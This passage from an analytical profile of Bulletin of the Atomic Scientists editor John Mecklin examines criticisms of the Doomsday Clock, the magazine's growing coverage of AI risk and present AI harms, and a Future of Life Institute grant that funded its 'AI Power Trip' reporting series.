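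Setting the clock to the second is another weakness. The board moved the hand two minutes in 2015 and one second in 2025. It had little room left, since the hand can't pass midnight, but nobody can judge the state of the world to the nearest second. The size of the recent changes therefore carries almost no information, though the direction of a change carries some.

Combining several dangers in one clock time creates a different problem, because the time can't show which danger has grown. A nuclear war could destroy cities in an afternoon, while climate change does its damage over decades. When Benedict added climate change in 2007, some board members said she was diluting the message, and so did the Chicago Tribune. Mecklin recalled that the board was still arguing about it when he arrived in 2011, though less than before. Benedict answered that the founders had cared about dangerous technologies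 in general. That is a good reason to cover climate change in the magazine, but a weaker one for combining it with nuclear war on the clock.

Some critics think the board is worried about the wrong things. In a 2026 interview with its chair, the physicist Daniel Holz, Liron Shapira agreed that doom seemed imminent but asked why the board didn't treat rogue artificial intelligence as the most urgent danger. The board can't give much of an answer through the Clock itself, because the Clock combines every danger into a single time and doesn't show which one the board considers most urgent.

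Mecklin said in 2015 that attempts to portray the Clock as ideological had largely failed, and he called it a "remarkably" shared image. In 2017 the board cited Trump's words, and in 2026 it accused his administration of a war on renewable energy. The board also criticized Russia and China, and it could hardly discuss American climate policy without mentioning the president. Still, a Trump supporter would probably consider the image less widely shared than Mecklin did.

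Mecklin replied to the critics in June 2026, when Salon asked whether the Clock was a gimmick. "Yes, it's a metaphor. No, it's not a scientific calculation," he said. He called it a judgment by about 18 of the best experts in their fields, and asked what critics would replace it with. He also argued that nothing else explains existential risk to as many people, putting the Clock's audience in the high tens of millions or low hundreds of millions.

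That audience figure is Mecklin's own rough estimate. Herbert Lin, who rejoined the board that month, spoke more cautiously of "the millions reached" each year in the Bulletin's *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board*. Even the lower figure is far more than the Bulletin's monthly readership, so Mecklin has a strong answer to anyone who calls the Clock useless for getting attention. But the Clock's reach doesn't answer the charge that its setting is arbitrary, because an arbitrary setting could also reach a hundred million people.

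His point about expert judgment is more relevant. Patients are right to take a doctor's prognosis seriously even though the doctor can't calculate it exactly. But a doctor can name the illness and roughly estimate the chance of recovery, and other doctors can check those claims against what happens. The board publishes a single clock time with a list of reasons. If its members also gave their separate estimates of the chance of nuclear war or a catastrophic pandemic, outsiders could see where they disagreed and how their views had changed. The Clock could stay on the cover as the simple version.

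The clock's reach doesn't show how its warnings affect people, either. The hand has stood at two minutes to midnight or less since 2018, and people may come to ignore a warning that is always urgent. Mecklin thought the yearly announcement had the opposite effect, because it gave the press a regular occasion to cover dangers it would otherwise neglect. The hundreds of thousands of visits to the website in January 2015 suggest that the announcement did draw attention, but they followed the largest move of his tenure, and they can't show whether the visitors learned anything or did anything afterward. Finding out would require comparing people who saw the announcement with similar people who didn't, and questioning both groups again some months later.

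## Artificial intelligence in his editing and his public statements

Mecklin was interested in artificial intelligence (AI) before he joined the Bulletin. In his 2025 conversation with Benedict, he recalled living in the same place as the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, a small research center founded in Pensacola, Florida. Kenneth Ford, a computer scientist who had worked at NASA, ran it at the time. Mecklin knew someone there and went to his evening presentations. By "2006 or so," it was clear to Mecklin that AI was "going to be a major deal." That was roughly between his jobs at SF Weekly and High Country News.

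He told this story almost twenty years later, and hindsight may have affected his memory of how early he was. But Benedict backed up part of it, saying that AI was one of the first things he talked about when he came to the Bulletin and that he had been right about it.

### From biosecurity to "disruptive technologies"

When Mecklin arrived in 2011, the Bulletin covered three areas: nuclear, climate and biosecurity. As deputy editor, he was largely responsible for biosecurity, which gradually became "disruptive technologies." He saw the new name as an opportunity. "What could be more disruptive than advances in artificial intelligence?" he asked Benedict. The broader name let the Bulletin cover AI without setting up a new department, which mattered because the magazine was, in his words, "a little underfunded."

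Biology later regained its own heading, and by June 2023 the website had separate tabs for biosecurity and disruptive technologies. In December 2025 Mecklin listed four main areas, the last of which was "other disruptive technologies, including notably artificial intelligence." In his 2026 interview with Salon, he called the disruptive technologies category a "grab bag" that also included biology and some nanotechnology.

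Mecklin said the first articles dealt with the ethics of AI and made the Bulletin a natural place for people worried about its existential risks. They were particularly concerned that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at almost every mental task, might "turn us all into pets or kill us all." He also credited Martin Rees, the British astronomer and member of the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, who had taken up the subject early at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Mecklin named none of the early articles and said only that they ran "fairly early," so his account doesn't show whether the Bulletin covered AI before other magazines did.

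AI was still a minor subject in the Bulletin in 2020. Mecklin told E. Tammy Kim, who profiled the magazine for CJR, that its coverage was about 40 percent nuclear and 40 percent climate. That left perhaps a fifth for disruptive technologies, such as AI and disinformation, which he called a "threat multiplier of the first two."

A threat multiplier makes another danger worse, whether or not it is dangerous by itself. False stories about climate science, for example, can worsen global warming by persuading enough voters that nothing needs to be done. AI is a threat multiplier because it can produce such stories cheaply and in large numbers.

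### What the board wrote about it

The Clock statements, which the Science and Security Board issued and Mecklin edited, treated AI in much the same way. In 2018 the board listed emerging technologies as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' third subject, after nuclear risk and climate change, and focused mainly on nuclear weapons. In 2020 it called online information warfare a "threat multiplier," according to *Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight*, a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Mecklin used the same phrase, but it isn't clear whether he took it from the board or the board took it from him.

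By 2025 the Bulletin listed AI by name among the dangers. SEJ's *‘Doomsday Clock’ Moves Closer To Midnight Amid Threats Like Climate Change* reported that the threats cited that January included the use of AI in military operations. The Daily Climate's *We’re 89 seconds from midnight* also listed AI and disinformation among the reasons for the setting. It reported a warning from the board's chair, Daniel Holz, that leaders would have only minutes to decide what to do in a nuclear crisis. With so little time, a government may be tempted to let software sort real warnings from false ones, and an error in that software could start a war, the kind of accident Mecklin feared most.

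The January 2026 statement added biology, and its proposals on AI concerned the design of biological threats as well as military uses.

AI became much more prominent between 2018 and 2026, but its role changed less. Both of the 2026 proposals are about AI making an older danger worse, and neither would do much about a superintelligence that escaped human control. "Stopping the Clock on catastrophic AI risk," an article in the Bulletin's anniversary issue the month before, had gone further. It argued that AI creates new global risks as well as aggravating existing ones, according to the contents page (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

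### Mecklin's own statements

Mecklin commented most fully on the risk of extinction from AI in June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Leading figures in the field had just signed a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sara Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin that the more than 350 signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, often called a godfather of AI. The organizers kept the statement short because the signers didn't necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

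The Columbia Journalism Review asked Mecklin by email what he thought of the warning. He replied that such warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the possible downsides of AI seriously and start "crafting management regimes" for it. He didn't say whether he thought the warning was true.

Most of his other answers described what other people thought. The interviewer asked whether AI figured in the Clock as a threat in its own right or only through its connection with nuclear weapons. Mecklin said that the board discussed how the threats intersect, and that scientists and policy experts disagreed significantly over whether "artificial general intelligence" would ever arrive and how long it might take. He said board members had discussed those differences, but he didn't take a side.

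He also treated artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as the same thing. Many people use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a machine that can do roughly what a person can across most kinds of mental work. Someone can expect that soon and still doubt that a machine vastly beyond human ability will follow. His remark therefore combined two disagreements, and it's hard to tell how much of each he had in mind.

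Goudarzi's article had mentioned criticism of AI developers for warning about systems they were building themselves. The sharpest question Mecklin faced was whether the Bulletin's founders had done the same after working on the atomic bomb. He said that Goudarzi had merely reported what some observers thought, and that the Bulletin had always published conflicting views. As an example he pointed to a Newsweek article that the Bulletin's chief executive had co-written, headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century." This was a fair defense of Goudarzi, but it avoided the comparison. Mecklin could have answered that the scientists of 1945 had nothing to sell, while Altman and Hassabis were still running companies that were racing to build the technology.

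That September the magazine devoted an issue, "The hype, peril, and promise of artificial intelligence," to whether AI could be managed so that its benefits far outweighed its harms. The introduction carried Mecklin's name, and a library catalog lists it as Mecklin's *Introduction* (2023), but ChatGPT-3.5 wrote it on his behalf, according to a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). That was a good way to show readers what the technology could do, but it makes the introduction poor evidence of what Mecklin believed. He also interviewed Paul Scharre, an expert on emerging military technology, about global power in the age of AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *large language models* page.

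AI came up regularly when outsiders asked him about the end of the world. The 21st Show, an Illinois public radio program, made him the first guest in a series on dangers to humankind. Its notice, *From nuclear war to AI, how to think about threats to humankind*, listed AI with nuclear war and global warming. In his conversation with Benedict that December, he used the line about pets to summarize a fear that other people brought to the Bulletin. Speaking for himself, he said much more mildly that AI was going to matter a great deal and was a natural subject for the magazine.

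In June 2026, Mecklin told Salon that "very stupidly, the U.S. and China are in an arms race" over AI, and that this did not have to happen. He said smart leaders would negotiate a way to keep the race from becoming expensive, unproductive and dangerous. He also complained that the technology industry, like the oil and gas industry, was using its vast resources to fend off regulation.

This was clearly his own view, and it followed from his view of nuclear weapons, where he also blamed leaders for refusing to talk. But he didn't say what the two countries should agree to limit, which is harder to decide for AI than for nuclear weapons. In 1991 the American and Russian governments could put warheads into storage and count what was left. AI software can be copied, and the same model can help write a company's code or an army's attack plans. An agreement on one use, such as keeping AI out of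 the decision to launch nuclear weapons, would probably be easier to reach than an agreement to stop racing. The board's proposals in January were closer to this narrower approach.

Mecklin's last major byline on the subject was *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026). Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders had met at the Vatican from July 14 to 16, 2026, and more than a dozen laureates signed a declaration in Rome on the final day. The article reported their warning that the "AI-nuke nexus" was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions. The laureates urged leaders to halt the AI and nuclear arms races and asked the public to mobilize. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reported that they also called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations.

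Much of this resembles what Mecklin had told Salon a month earlier, but the demands and the historical argument were the laureates'. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) argues that the world missed a chance to avoid living in permanent fear when nuclear weapons were first being developed. The Bulletin labeled the article analysis, and reporting on a meeting doesn't mean endorsing everything the participants signed.

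In the 2023, 2025 and 2026 interviews, Mecklin never gave a date or a probability for superintelligence. He was far more willing to make specific claims about nuclear war, and described the likely paths to it in detail. His caution was appropriate for a journalist with no technical training in AI, but it left readers unable to tell whether he considered superintelligence a serious prospect or only a possibility that a magazine about existential risk should cover.

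### Present harms

Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. Goudarzi's 2023 article quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to draw attention away from data theft, wasted energy, bias and the pollution of public information. Lennard (2026) made a similar case in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writing that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centers and AI war machines while executives get rich.

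Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, argued that AI firms use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while gaining more influence over regulation. The Salon interviewer raised much the same suspicion with Mecklin, using Altman as the example. Mecklin agreed that the risks were difficult to explain to the public amid so many distractions, then talked about the defense budget.

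A company's self-interest is a good reason to distrust the rules it proposes, but the danger can still be real. Rees and the laureates in Rome had no AI company to protect, and they were worried too.

Mecklin's best reply to the charge of distraction came from a 2022 interview about climate coverage, which the Columbia Journalism Review quoted the following year. He said the Bulletin covered the most important things "first and most strongly," because if people neglected existential problems, "there won't be a civilization for those issues to play themselves out in." This argument is persuasive about nuclear war, since the weapons exist and false alarms have happened. It is less persuasive about superintelligence, because Mecklin never said how likely that danger was, and the attention an uncertain danger deserves depends partly on its likelihood.

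Despite Bender's complaint, the Bulletin did cover present harms, and it seems to have given them more attention than rogue superintelligence. Goudarzi's *Popping the chatbot hype balloon* (2023), written for that year's AI issue, discussed fears of humanlike machines alongside bias, misinformation and the harvesting of personal data, and looked at the human labor behind chatbots. Other articles covered Russian propaganda meant to corrupt chatbots, and the reliability of military AI in Iran. In the anniversary issue, two of the four main articles on disruptive technology were about fake media and social media algorithms.

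### The Future of Life Institute's money

The other objection concerns the funder, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute lists about 134,000 signatures for the statement.

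In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a recommended grant of $315,975 to the Bulletin. According to the institute's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), the money was for articles investigating how AI developers gain power in politics, information control and military systems. In October the Bulletin announced "The AI Power Trip," a year-long project on how the people and organizations developing AI were gaining control of governance, information, energy, the military-industrial complex and more. The Bulletin thanked the institute for its support in the announcement, *The AI Power Trip* (2025).

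The grant page doesn't name the series, but it is almost certainly the project the grant funded. The funder is the same, the subjects nearly match, and the announcement came three months after the grant. In December Mecklin also described a year-long AI project that included "major investigative reporting efforts" and had significant funding from the institute.

The grant was large for a magazine like the Bulletin. Experts wrote most of its articles for free, and Mecklin told CJR in 2020 that he could pay two or three dollars a word for only a few stories a year. At those rates, a 5,000-word investigation costs $10,000 to $15,000 in writer's fees, so the grant would cover between 20 and 30 of them if none of it went to editing or travel. In 2011 Mecklin had doubted that any alternative weekly would again pay for an investigation like "Fallout," but at the Bulletin a donor with a cause paid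 for investigations.

The funding raises an obvious concern that the donor influenced the results. The Bulletin publishes an editorial independence policy on its website, and both the October announcement and Mecklin's December article named the funder. Disclosure helps readers know where to be suspicious, but they can't learn from it which stories the editors would have chosen without the money.

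There are some reasons to think the institute didn't buy Mecklin's opinions with its grant. According to him and Benedict, he was interested in AI long before the grant. The institute's Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark already had an article on the Bulletin's website around the time of the January 2025 Clock announcement, so the grant wasn't what got them published there, though the article suggests that the two organizations were already friendly. In 2026 Mecklin called for negotiations between governments, without repeating the institute's demand for a ban.

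A funder is more likely to affect the choice of subject than the facts in any one article. The institute wants governments to restrain AI companies, and a series about those companies grabbing power helps its case even if every word is accurate. The subject was still a good one, and close to what Lennard and Ahmed wanted journalists to look at. The institute worries about superintelligence, yet it paid for reporting on the power that AI companies already have, which is some evidence against the claim that the first concern crowds out the second.

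The institute itself tries to shape how governments treat AI. If the Bulletin investigated the influence of groups like its funder as hard as it investigated the companies, that would be much better evidence of its independence than a policy on a website.
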